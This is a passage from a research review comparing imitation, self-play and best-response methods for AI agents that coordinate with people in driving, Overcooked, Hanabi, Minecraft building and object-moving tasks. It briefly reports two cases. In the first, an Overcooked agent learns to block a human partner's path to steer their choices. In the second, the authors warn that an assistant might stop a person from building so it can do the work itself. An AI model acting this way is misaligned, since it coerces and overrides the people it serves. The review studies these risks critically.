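To test them, the researchers put one agent into traffic scenes where all the other cars repeated their recorded movements. In 10,000 scenes absent from training, the results were:

| Agent | Reached the goal | Left the road | Hit another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
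| Self-play with the anchor | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The anchor almost halved self-play's collision rate, but not to below the clone's. The clone's rate makes it look safer than it was, because the simulator removes cars that leave the road, which gave the clone fewer chances to hit anyone. The anchored agent also left the road more often than plain self-play did. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that the off-road rate rose with the strength of the penalty, and they take this as a sign that the agents still copied some of the clone's bad actions.

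Later work has changed both the anchor and the amount of practice. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe a 2025 system called SPACeR, which used an anchor trained on 500,000 recorded scenes and about a billion steps of practice. They took the opposite approach, with very little human data and 20 billion steps of self-play, equivalent to some 63 years of driving. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They compared it with SMART, a leading imitation method that also receives some fine-tuning in simulation. The figures are again for one agent among recorded drivers, and "at fault" means that the agent caused the collision:

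| Human data | Anchored: at fault | Anchored: all collisions | Anchored: left the road | SMART: at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | – | – | 1.6% |

With 30 minutes of data, the anchored agent caused fewer collisions than an imitation agent trained on 52 days. With 10 minutes, it caused about as many (1.4% compared with 1.6%). But the 10-minute agent was involved in more collisions overall than the agent with no anchor, perhaps because other cars ran into it more often. Every anchored agent left the road almost twice as often as the unanchored one, or more, as one would expect if the agents had learned some of the clone's errors.

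The anchored agents also took longer to arrive, averaging 64 steps instead of 38. Cornelisse and colleagues count this as an improvement, since the unanchored agents drove very fast and people don't usually try to arrive as soon as possible. Whether slowness is good or bad depends on what the score leaves out. In Overcooked, an agent anchored to stand still as often as people do would deliver fewer soups.

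Recorded drivers can't brake, wave someone through or get annoyed in response to the agent. Both driving studies therefore show how well an agent fits in with what people did, but not how people would respond to it.

### Learning from human games without copying them

The methods above all need a simulator, so that the agent can practise or search. Offline reinforcement learning works from stored recordings alone, as cloning does, but it also uses the rewards in them. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to games between people in Overcooked. For each recorded step, with state *s*, action *a*, reward *r* and next state *s′*, the method adjusts its estimates *Q* to reduce

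$$\big(Q(s,a)-[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\,]\big)^2+\alpha\Big[\log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}-Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where *a′* is the action the agent would take next and γ discounts later rewards. The first term makes the value of an action agree with the reward it brings plus the value of the situation it leads to. The second lowers the estimates for actions that people didn't take, which would otherwise be unreliable guesses. It is also exactly the cross-entropy loss of a clone that chooses actions in proportion to *e<sup>Q</sup>*. Offline reinforcement learning of this kind therefore has an anchor to human play built in, and α sets its strength.

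The first term lets the agent combine parts of different games. In one recording, a player changes their mind and leaves a dish on the counter. In another, a player picks up a nearby dish. Nobody passes a dish on purpose, but the agent can learn that people are likely to pick up a dish left near them. A clone would reproduce each event about as often as it occurred, without tending to combine them.

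Hong and colleagues recorded 20 ordinary games of 1,200 steps each, and five in which one player had a secret side task of moving ingredients to counters. They then changed the goal by doubling the reward for soups delivered by the human partner in one kitchen, and for soups made only of tomatoes in another. Ten people played with the resulting agent, a plain clone, a clone trained on the ten highest-scoring recordings and an FCP agent. There were 30 games of 400 steps for each combination of kitchen and agent.

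In this study, people played with a plain clone, unlike in the human studies of BR-BC, FCP and piKL3. Offline reinforcement learning scored higher than both clones and FCP on the standard task and the two new ones. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* gives its average score as 220 when human deliveries counted double, about 50% more than the best alternative, and 165 with the tomato bonus, about twice the best alternative. The standard task is the fairer test of imitation, because a clone cannot pursue a bonus that its demonstrators weren't seeking. The result supports the view that human data helps an agent more when it is trained to maximize its score than when it is trained to copy people. However, the study did not test BR-BC and had only ten participants.

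In a second experiment, the agent also summarised its human partner's recent behaviour as a short vector, an estimate of the partner's current strategy. This helped considerably, unlike the memory in the clones that Niemantsverdriet trained. When tomatoes earned a bonus that the partner didn't know about, the agent learned to stand between the partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, and then to return to its own work. An agent trained as a best response to a fixed clone can't learn to teach its partner in this way.

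Hong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the agent influenced people. The first is that teams earned more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, though some increase is inevitable when every game starts with empty pots. The second, stronger piece is that all the agents scored about the same when the partner was a script that always fetched onions, so the agent's advantage depended on having a partner who could change.

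An agent that can steer people towards a better strategy can also steer them towards a worse one if its reward is wrong, and people may object to being steered even when the reward is right. Micah Carroll, the lead author of the 2019 Overcooked study, told Science News that blocking someone's path could count as coercion, and that people have no way yet to tell a system which kinds of influence they accept. The team's score doesn't reflect this objection, since a soup earns the same points whether the person chose the tomatoes freely or couldn't reach the onions.

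## Comparing the methods in Hanabi, and the limits of cloned test partners

Most coordination experiments compare only a few methods, and each experiment uses its own partners, so the methods are hard to rank across studies. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues launched in 2025, tests nearly all of these methods in Hanabi with the same partners. But those partners are human proxies, so the ranking applies to people only if the proxies respond to an unfamiliar agent roughly as people would.

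### How the challenge works

Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, whose players follow a published system of conventions. They first trained clones on these games. Unlike the usual Overcooked clones, these networks have memory, so a prediction can depend on everything the player has seen so far. The team also shuffled the colour names during training, which taught the clones to treat red and blue hints alike.

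They then turned each clone into a proxy by training it further in self-play, with the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{RL}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{BC}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

where *L<sub>RL</sub>* is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and λ lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The penalty resembles the one in piKL, but the KL divergence runs the other way, so the agent pays most for giving a low probability to moves that the clone favours. There are two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games.

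Entrants receive 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. The team keeps the proxies and the rest of the data private, and each registered entrant gets one run of 1,000 test games per setting through an online interface, so nobody can train against the test. Dizdarević and colleagues trained their own data-based entries on 1,000 of the released games in each setting and used the others to choose between versions.

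### The two-player ranking

These are the scores on the initial leaderboard. "Prediction loss" is the cross-entropy on held-out human games, so lower is better.

| Method | Human games used | Mean score | Median | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| BR-BC | 1,000 | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
| FCP | None | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
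| Regularised agent | 1,000 | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 0 | – |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| *For comparison:* BR-BC with a full-data clone | About 100,000 | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 |
| *For comparison:* human proxies | About 100,000 | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |

The regularised agent is trained the same way as the proxies, but with about a hundredth of the data. Other-Play is a form of self-play that treats equivalent features of the game, such as the five colours, as interchangeable, so a convention can't depend on a colour's name. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, received each position described in words. It played only 100 games, and its results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

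Scores run from 0 to 25, so their standard deviation can't exceed 12.5, and the standard error of an average over 1,000 games is at most 0.4. Off-belief learning's lead over BR-BC is therefore too large to be explained by random card deals, while FCP and Other-Play are effectively tied. But each method was tested with only one trained agent, and another training run might have changed the order.

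The clone came last, as researchers had expected an imitation agent to. It scored far below self-play, whereas the imitation agent in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked simulations had scored above self-play.

### Why the best predictor scored worst

The clone had the lowest prediction loss of any entrant and the lowest score. Its top choice matched the person's move 46% of the time, compared with 25% for BR-BC.

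BR-BC predicts human moves poorly because an agent trained only for reward can settle on one of several equally good moves in a Hanabi position and give the others almost no probability. When a person chose one of those other moves, the prediction loss is large. A move given a probability of one in a billion adds 20.7 to the loss. The agent's choice doesn't hurt its partner if it was just as useful as the person's.

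The clone's low score comes from the rule that a third wrong card reduces the score to zero. Suppose a clone plays 12 cards in a game and its partner never plays a wrong one. If each of the clone's plays has a 10% chance of being wrong, the team scores zero this way in 11% of games. That rises to 44% of games at a 20% error rate and 92% at a 40% error rate. Yet cross-entropy doesn't distinguish playing a wrong card from a harmless difference over which hint to give.

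The leaderboard clone had a mean score of 2.12 and a median of zero, so it must have lost most of its games outright. If the team averaged 20 points in the games it survived, about 89% of its games would have ended at zero.

The clones that became the proxies isolate this effect, because each clone and its proxy have the same network and the same human data. Here each agent plays with copies of itself:

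| | Clones, two players | Proxies, two players | Clones, three players | Proxies, three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human moves predicted | 67% | 63% | 51% | 44% |
| Average score | 19.0 to 19.6 | 22.6 to 23.0 | 5.2 to 7.3 | 20.9 to 21.2 |
| Games that scored zero | 11% to 18% | 0.1% or less | 66% to 76% | 0.2% to 0.3% |

Reinforcement learning made the two-player agents slightly worse at predicting people but reduced their zero-score games more than 100-fold. The clones also scored a perfect 25 in 16% to 20% of two-player games. They had learned to play well in familiar positions but not to avoid disastrous mistakes in unfamiliar ones.

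A method can still be good at both prediction and coordination. Off-belief learning had the highest score and the third-lowest prediction loss among the entrants, although it was trained without any human games.

### How much of the gap is due to data

The leaderboard compares BR-BC with a clone when both have 1,000 games. With the full dataset, BR-BC's score rose from 19.41 to 22.59, almost matching the proxies' score. Dizdarević and colleagues did not enter a clone trained on the full dataset. They did train one for a separate experiment, where it averaged 19.53 with a copy of itself and generally scored higher with a regularised agent.

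More data seems to raise the clone's score by at least 17 points and BR-BC's by about three. Most of the clone's deficit on the leaderboard comes from a shortage of human games, and with 100,000 games BR-BC's advantage over the clone would probably be three points or less. Training a best response makes a very large difference when data are scarce. BR-BC trained on 1,000 games did about as well with the proxies as a clone trained on 100,000 did with itself.

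Fukushima and Puphal provide further evidence that too little data is the main problem. They trained one clone on 1,700 of the released human games and another on the same amount of play by an off-belief learning agent. When each clone played with copies of itself, the clone of human play scored zero in every game and the clone of the agent scored zero in 97.2% of games. The agent always chooses the same move in a given situation, so inconsistent demonstrators can't be the main reason for these failures. A clone of the agent trained on 20,000 games closely reproduced the agent's pattern of conventions, with a correlation of 0.97 across types of situation.

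BR-BC learns a surprising amount from such a poor partner. Its training starts with self-play and shifts gradually to play with the clone between one and six billion steps, so it has learned the game before it has to rely on the clone. Presumably it then learns to choose hints that even a clumsy partner won't misread, which would help with a better partner too.

### Off-belief learning

A team led by Hengyuan Hu introduced off-belief learning in 2021 to stop agents from developing private codes. In self-play, an agent learns what its partner's hints mean from what followed them in practice, so any code can work, however arbitrary. Off-belief learning instead fixes in advance how the agent interprets past actions.

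A player who has seen the history τ has to estimate the hidden cards *z*. In off-belief learning, the estimate assumes that a fixed base policy π<sub>0</sub> chose all the earlier actions *a<sub>t</sub>*:

$$B(z\mid\tau)\;\propto\;P(z)\prod_t \pi_0(a_t\mid z,\tau_t)$$

During training, the method samples the hidden cards from this belief and values each move by how the game would continue if both players then followed the policy being learned.

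At level 1 the base policy is random. A random player is almost equally likely to give a particular hint for any cards that make it true, so the product barely favours one possibility over another. The agent must therefore rely on the hint's literal meaning and the cards it can see. Each later level uses the finished policy from the level below as its base policy.

Suppose a player's partner hints that one of their cards is red. No red card is visible and the red stack is empty, so only a red 1 can be played. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, and a level-1 agent gives the card a 30% chance of being playable. But a level-1 partner tends to hint at useful cards. If it would give this hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, a level-2 agent calculates

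$$\frac{0.3\times0.6}{0.3\times0.6+0.7\times0.1}=72\%$$

and is much more willing to play the card. The hint has acquired a second meaning, and that meaning follows from the rules of the game instead of from chance events early in training.

People on hanab.live use the same convention. Fukushima and Puphal found that when level-5 agents played a card immediately after a colour hint about it, the literal information implied a 41% chance of failure, but only 0.8% of the plays failed. The failure rate was 40.3 percentage points below the literal prediction for the agents and 40.9 points below it for people. Across the types of situations where the agents and people behave alike, the average difference between them fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. An agent can therefore reach the most common human conventions by reasoning about what a sensible partner would hint, which probably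 explains how off-belief learning beat every entrant that had human data.

Level-5 agents do not arrive at every convention that people use. Experienced players use a "finesse", in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different, unhinted card. Fukushima and Puphal counted 193 occasions when a person played an unhinted card straight after a colour hint about another card. These plays should have failed 69.6% of the time but failed only 5.7%. Level-5 agents rarely make such plays and gain little when they do. One explanation Fukushima and Puphal suggest is that reasoning from a fixed base policy can't express this kind of hint.

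### Why FCP fell behind BR-BC

In Strouse and colleagues' 2021 Overcooked study, people scored higher with FCP than with BR-BC. In two-player Hanabi, FCP scored 5.4 points lower than BR-BC, even though it had a larger population of training partners. Dizdarević and colleagues trained 36 self-play agents and saved four versions of each, making 144 partners, compared with 96 in the 2021 study.

The game probably accounts for much of the reversal. Practice with weak partners teaches an Overcooked agent to do the whole job alone, but a Hanabi player can't do that because they never see their own cards. They need to know what their partner's hints mean, and self-play agents can settle on any of a huge number of codes. A code that gives each of the five colours a different meaning has 120 equally good versions, so a population of 36 must miss most of them, and the human system may resemble none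 of them. Off-belief learning also had no human data, so FCP's problem seems to be the kind of partners it practised with.

BR-BC also had more human data than in 2021. One thousand Hanabi games contain about 65,000 human moves, more than ten times what each clone in Strouse and colleagues' study learned from. BR-BC also outscored FCP when playing with people in Liang and colleagues' later Overcooked study, where it had more human play to learn from.

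The choice of test partner may also have helped BR-BC. Strouse and colleagues tested with people, while the Hanabi proxies began as clones of players from the same community that BR-BC's practice partner copied. A leaderboard without human players can't show how much this helped.

### A different order with three players

| Method | Human games used | Mean score | Median | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
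| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 14.62 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 14.38 | 18 | – |
| Regularised agent | 1,000 | 14.03 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Other-Play | None | 12.87 | 18 | 6.40 |
| BR-BC | 1,000 | 11.89 | 12 | 29.89 |
| FCP | None | 11.55 | 6 | 5.97 |
| Self-play | None | 6.34 | 0 | 8.60 |
| Clone | 1,000 | 3.31 | 0 | 0.70 |
| *For comparison:* BR-BC with a full-data clone | About 46,000 | 18.80 | 19 | 7.53 |
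| *For comparison:* human proxies | About 46,000 | 20.86 | 21 | 0.62 |

Off-belief learning is missing because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player version. They say DeepSeek-R1 outperforms all the other baselines, but it played only 100 games. The standard error of its average score could be as high as 1.25, so its lead of 0.6 over the regularised agent could easily be due to chance.

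In the three-player game, the clone again predicts best and scores worst. BR-BC, however, scores 2.1 points below the regularised agent, compared with 6.7 above it in the two-player game. This is probably because BR-BC has to practise with one or two clones that play badly. Even the three-player clones trained on the full dataset scored zero in at least two-thirds of their own games, and a clone trained on 1,000 games is presumably worse. With the full dataset, BR-BC's score rises by 6.9 points, more than twice its gain in the two-player game.

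Seating also affects scores in the three-player test. An entrant sometimes fills two of the three seats, so part of its score depends on how well it plays with its own copy. This suits the regularised agent, which trained in self-play, but hurts the clone, because two copies in one game have twice as many chances to lose a life. In a separate test, a full-data clone averaged 7.19 with two copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. Competent partners can therefore make up for many of a clone's failings, although both proxies were copies of one agent that had started out as the same clone.

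### How well the proxies stand in for people

Dizdarević and colleagues checked how closely the proxies' play resembles human play. The proxies predict human moves nearly as well as the clones do. They give hints on 45% to 48% of the turns when they can, compared with 47% to 49% in the human games, and have about as much information as human players do about the cards they play. The team also went through one game move by move and judged that 88% of the proxies' moves followed the community's conventions. The penalty is essential to keeping the proxies' play humanlike. When the team trained a clone further in self-play without the penalty, the share of human moves it predicted fell from 67% to 33%, and the new agent coordinated poorly with the original clone.

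Matching averages are weak evidence that an agent behaves like a person. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) compared people with trained agents in a spacecraft-landing game. People and the ordinary agents both touched no control 45% of the time, but the agents pressed the side thrusters 6.1 times a second, compared with 0.9 for people. A check based on idle time alone would have wrongly accepted these agents as humanlike.

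All the Hanabi checks also rely on games between people, or on clones trained on those games. They show that the proxies play much as experienced people play with each other, but not how people would respond to an agent that breaks the conventions, as most entrants do. Dizdarević and colleagues call direct play with people the ultimate validation of the proxies and leave it to future work.

They argue that the proxies are not static, because a proxy with memory can take its partner's unexpected moves into account during a game. That is true, but the proxy learned from players who shared conventions, so its data contained few examples of players adjusting to someone who didn't share them. It also carries no memory from one game to the next, while a person who has lost three games with an agent will play the fourth differently.

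People play differently with different agents. *The Convention Gap* analyses 2,040 Hanabi games in which 228 people each played with one or more of three programs. Judged by literal information alone, the cards people played had a similar chance of failing with all three, between 38% and 41%. The plays actually failed 34.4% of the time with a program that gives informative hints without reasoning about intentions, and as little as 14.4% of the time with one that does reason about them. A proxy trained only on games between humans would have no examples of how people cope with the less helpful program.

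### Conventions that disappear in cloning

A clone may resemble people on average and still lack some of their conventions. Fukushima and Puphal paired their clone of human play with a level-5 agent and compared the clone's results with the literal prediction in each type of situation. When a colour hint about the newest card was followed by an immediate play, the clone beat the prediction by 59.9 points, at least as much as people do. After a colour hint about a different card, people beat the prediction by 61.3 points, but the clone fell 5.7 points short of it. When the clone played its newest card without a hint about it, the play failed 95.5% of the time.

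Fukushima and Puphal conclude that cloning preserves frequent conventions and loses rare ones, since each kind of unhinted play makes up only about 1% of the training plays. That seems likely, but they paired the clone with an agent that almost never uses the finesse. A person who knew the finesse perfectly would also misread that agent's hints and play the wrong cards. The experiment therefore can't show whether the clone failed to learn a convention or its partner didn't share it.

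The experiment didn't include the challenge's proxies, which learned from far more games and then trained further. They may have kept the rare conventions. If they didn't, the leaderboard overstates how well off-belief learning would do with real experts, because its agents lack the same conventions, which would hurt their play with experts but not with the proxies.

### Whether a cloned partner changes the ranking

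Agents can score higher with a test partner if they practised with partners of the same kind. This makes BR-BC's score of 22.59 especially hard to interpret, because its practice partner and the proxies learned from the same 100,000 games. Carroll and colleagues split their data in 2019 to avoid this problem.

Splitting the data removes only part of the problem. In Simmons and colleagues' landing game, one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The researchers trained agents with four kinds of simulated partner, then tested each agent with new partners of every kind. An FCP agent averaged 280.1 with unseen partners that came from the same procedure as its training partners, and 232.6 with the other kinds. Part of the drop arose because one of the other kinds, which has human-like delays and limits of perception, was difficult for every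 agent. Without those partners, the published averages still imply a loss of about 22 points. None of these partners was a clone, but two clones that share a design and a pool of players could easily produce the same effect.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* allows a more direct check, because it tested hidden-utility self-play (HSP) and its rivals both with the 2019 Overcooked clones and with 60 people:

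| Kitchen | With cloned partners | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | HSP ahead | No clear difference |
| Coordination Ring | HSP level with the best rival | No clear difference |
| Counter Circuit | HSP level with the best rival | HSP significantly ahead |

Testing with clones led to the wrong conclusion in two of the three kitchens. Some of the disagreement could be noise or adaptation, because only about 12 people played in each kitchen and they had time to get used to the agents before the scored games. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the clones, which they consider too limited to reproduce the variety of human play. Carroll and colleagues had also found that their clone was a very poor model of people in Counter Circuit. A fourth kitchen, Distant Tomato, offers tomatoes as well as onions, and the 2019 clones can't play there. The researchers wrote scripted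 partners instead, and HSP scored ten times as much as its rivals when paired with one that always used tomatoes. Almost all the participants in that kitchen also thought HSP was the best partner.

Even a proxy that predicted scores perfectly would not measure what people think of an agent. *The Convention Gap* cites a 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, in which people preferred rule-based agents to agents trained by reinforcement learning, although the scores were similar.

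Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test whether rankings with simulated partners predict rankings with people. They plan to test this with 100 participants, each of whom will play with all four types of agent from the landing game. The result will bear on simulated partners in general, but none of the four types is trained with a clone.

### People who played with a clone

The most direct evidence on imitation comes from having people play with the imitation agent itself. Hong and colleagues found that ten people playing Overcooked scored lower with a plain clone than with an agent trained by offline reinforcement learning on the same recordings. This matches the order on the Hanabi leaderboard. But their clone learned from only 25 recorded games, and the Hanabi results suggest that a clone does worst, relative to other methods, when data are scarce.

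A Hanabi experiment could test the case where data are plentiful. In a study that *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on, 94 people each played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. If each person also played two rounds with a clone trained on 100,000 human games and two with a best response to that clone, the experiment would measure *J*(*c*, *h*) and *J*(BR(*c*), *h*) with the same people. The proxy scores suggest that people would score at most a few points higher with the best response than with the clone, and a difference that small could depend on how people adapt to each agent.

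## Assistants and robots that must infer what the person wants

In Overcooked and Hanabi, both players know what earns points. When an assistant helps someone build a house, only that person knows which house they want, so the assistant has to infer it from their actions. The assistant can't adopt the person's policy, because that policy depends on a goal the assistant can't see. The earlier comparison between copying a person and responding to one therefore no longer applies directly, and a designer who wants to use imitation must first decide whom the assistant should imitate.

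### Copying the builder or copying a helper

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe this situation as an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share a reward that depends on a goal θ, and only the human sees θ. The person's policy *h* depends on the current state and the goal, while the assistant's policy π depends on the history τ of everything that has happened so far. The best response to the person maximises

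$$J(\pi,h)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t,x_t,y_t;\theta)\right]$$

where *x* is the assistant's action, *y* is the person's, and γ discounts later rewards.

One way to imitate is to record people who know the goal, delete the goal from the records and train a clone on the rest. With unlimited data, the clone's policy is

$$c(x\mid\tau)=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid\tau)\,h(x\mid s,\theta)$$

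In effect, the clone draws a goal at random, in proportion to how likely each goal looks, and acts on it. Suppose the evidence so far gives a 60% chance that the person wants a red roof and a 40% chance that they want a blue one. The right block earns a point and the wrong block loses one. A clone that places red 60% of the time and blue 40% of the time would average 0.04 points per block, while always placing red would average 0.2. Digging a foundation that both houses need, or waiting until the person has placed the first roof block, would be better still. The clone is unlikely to wait, because the builders in its data already knew what they wanted.

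The clone's own guesses can also mislead it. In the records, a red block on the roof meant that the builder wanted a red roof. If the clone places a red block there by guesswork, it may then treat that block as evidence that the person wants a red roof, and finish the whole roof in red.

The other way is to record a human helper who couldn't see the goal either. Those records contain waiting and hedging, but a clone of the helper learns the helper's guesses as well as their skill. If the helper tends to assume that roofs are red, the clone will tend to act on the same assumption.

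### A building task with a hidden plan

Laidlaw and colleagues built their assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a block-building video game. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. The goal is a house designed by participants in an earlier study. More than 10<sup>400</sup> goals are possible, whereas earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than 20. The training set excluded the test houses.

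If *d*(*s*, θ) is the smallest number of blocks that the players must place or break to turn state *s* into the goal, the reward for a step that leads to state *s′* is

$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

A correct block therefore earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. An assistant that is right with probability *p* gains an average of 2*p* − 1 points per block, so placing a block raises its expected score only when *p* is above 50%.

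This makes the task hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, the algorithm Carroll and colleagues had used in Overcooked. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of many variants built 7.2% of the house. It was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building and doing the work itself.

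### Modelling the builder

The assistant needs a simulated person to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes. In half of these, an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers trained clones of the builders, who could see the plan, and combined the clones with planning by the piKL method. They also trained two builders by reinforcement learning alone. These are the results for the builders working alone, with the clone and piKL model trained on all 18 episodes:

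| Builder | Prediction loss | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Clone with piKL planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 95% |

The clone predicted people's moves best but built far too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Planning brought its speed close to people's and made its predictions only slightly worse. The speeds are close partly because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the planning strength with people's speed in mind.

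They then trained an assistant with each of eight simulated builders and tested every assistant with all eight builders. The piKL builders seemed to produce the best assistants, so the team used one of them for the main comparison.

### Planning without seeing the goal

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. The search simulates many sequences of moves, focusing on those that look promising. An assistant can't work out exactly what each action leads to, as AlphaZero can with each move, because it doesn't know the person's goal or what they will do next.

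AssistanceZero therefore trains one network, with a memory, to make four predictions from the history: which assistant actions are promising, how much reward is still to come, what the person will do next, and which block belongs at each location in the finished house. Each simulation then runs as follows:

1. The search picks the assistant action *x* with the highest value of

$$Q(\tau,x)+c\,\pi(x\mid\tau)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(\tau,b)}}{1+N(\tau,x)}$$

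where *Q* is the average result of that action so far, *N* counts how often the search has tried each action, and *c* sets how readily it tries neglected ones.

2. It draws the person's action from the network's prediction.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goals that the network considers possible.
4. It adds both actions to the history and repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't tried before. The network estimates the remaining reward there, and the search updates its averages.

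The person's simulated action becomes part of the history, so the search can account for what the person's next move will reveal about the goal. The network trains on stretches of simulated play where the true goal is known, and also learns to choose the actions that the search rated highest.

When the AssistanceZero assistant worked with a cloned builder on new houses, it built 27% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the builder placed or broke from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during play. Without a memory, it built nothing useful. Memory had made little difference to the Overcooked agents that Laidlaw and Dragan trained, but an assistant that can't see the goal has to infer it from the person's past actions.

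### Imitation-trained assistants in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues built two imitation assistants for comparison. For the first, they had a cloned builder construct 10,000 houses and trained a network to predict its moves without seeing the plans. This "pretrained" assistant works like autocomplete, acting when it is confident about the person's next move. For the second, they trained the same network further on the human helper's actions, as developers fine-tune a language model on example answers. They tried 540 combinations of training settings to find the best one.

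Each assistant worked with the piKL builder on new houses:

| Assistant | House finished | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had an advantage here because it was trained with the same simulated builder. A study with 16 people gives a fairer test. Each participant built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: with no assistant, with the fine-tuned imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who couldn't see the plan. The participants didn't know which assistant they had, and none used the pretrained assistant.

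Participants rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points on either side. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than they did alone (p < .05, one-sided). They were impressed by its ability to learn from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

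The human expert was rated about 4.0, well above AssistanceZero, and a perfect copy of that expert would presumably have scored about the same. Since the expert's guesses about what the builder wanted were good enough, the imitation assistant probably failed mainly because nine episodes were too few to learn them from. AssistanceZero's model of the builder was learned from equally few recordings, but AssistanceZero also had a known reward, a collection of houses and unlimited simulated practice. The study therefore shows that practice can make up for a shortage of demonstrations, but it doesn't show how well an imitation assistant would do with plenty of them.

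### Moving objects together

*Moving Out* (Kang, Lee et al., 2025) studies teamwork in which both players know the task, but each must infer what the other intends and whether the other needs help. The players move objects into a goal region in a two-dimensional physics simulation. One player can easily move a small object but needs help with a large one, and both must push in compatible directions to turn a long object through a narrow gap. Positions and movements are continuous, so players can carry out the same plan in far more ways than in Overcooked.

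The benchmark has two tasks. For the first, 36 people recorded over 1,000 games on 12 fixed maps, and an agent trained on those games must work with unfamiliar partners. For the second, four experts recorded 720 games with objects of random shape, size and mass, and the agent must handle objects that were not in its training data.

Kang and colleagues compared three kinds of clone with agents trained by reinforcement learning in self-play. The strongest clone was a diffusion policy, which gradually refines random numbers into a sequence of actions. This lets it represent several ways of doing the same job. Even so, two copies of it delivered 38% of the objects in the first task and 31% in the second, with larger objects counting double.

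Their own method, BASS, adds two things to a clone. First, it varies the training data by slightly shifting the partner's recorded positions and by combining recordings. If a player starts and ends a stretch of play in nearly the same places in two games, BASS swaps the partner's movements between the games. Second, during play, the clone proposes several actions, a learned model predicts where each would leave the objects, and BASS chooses the action predicted to bring them closest to the goal.

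| Agent, playing with a copy of itself | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion clone | 38% | 31% |
| With more varied training data | 40% | 36% |
| With a choice between predicted outcomes | 47% | 42% |
| With both (BASS) | 50% | 43% |

Most of the gain came from choosing between outcomes, which adds a measure of success to imitation, much as piKL does. In the first task, however, a simpler clone with a memory gained more from the varied data. In the second task, replacing the learned predictions with the simulator's true physics improved the results further, so BASS still made errors in predicting how unfamiliar objects would move.

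The test with 32 people is more informative than pairing the clone with copies of itself, because a copy is not an unfamiliar partner. Each person played with both the plain diffusion clone and BASS. The clone left people waiting for help longer than it had left its own copy. BASS delivered significantly more objects than the clone, and participants rated it as more helpful. Kang and colleagues also measured three common failures. Failures to let go of an object during a handover fell from 80% with the clone to 34% with BASS, and failures to grasp a large object fell from 91% to 48%. Failures to come and help fell only from 69% to 56%, so choosing the best next step apparently does less to help an agent recognize when its partner needs it. No participant played with an agent trained by self-play or as a best response to a clone.

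### Cloning the people who use chatbots

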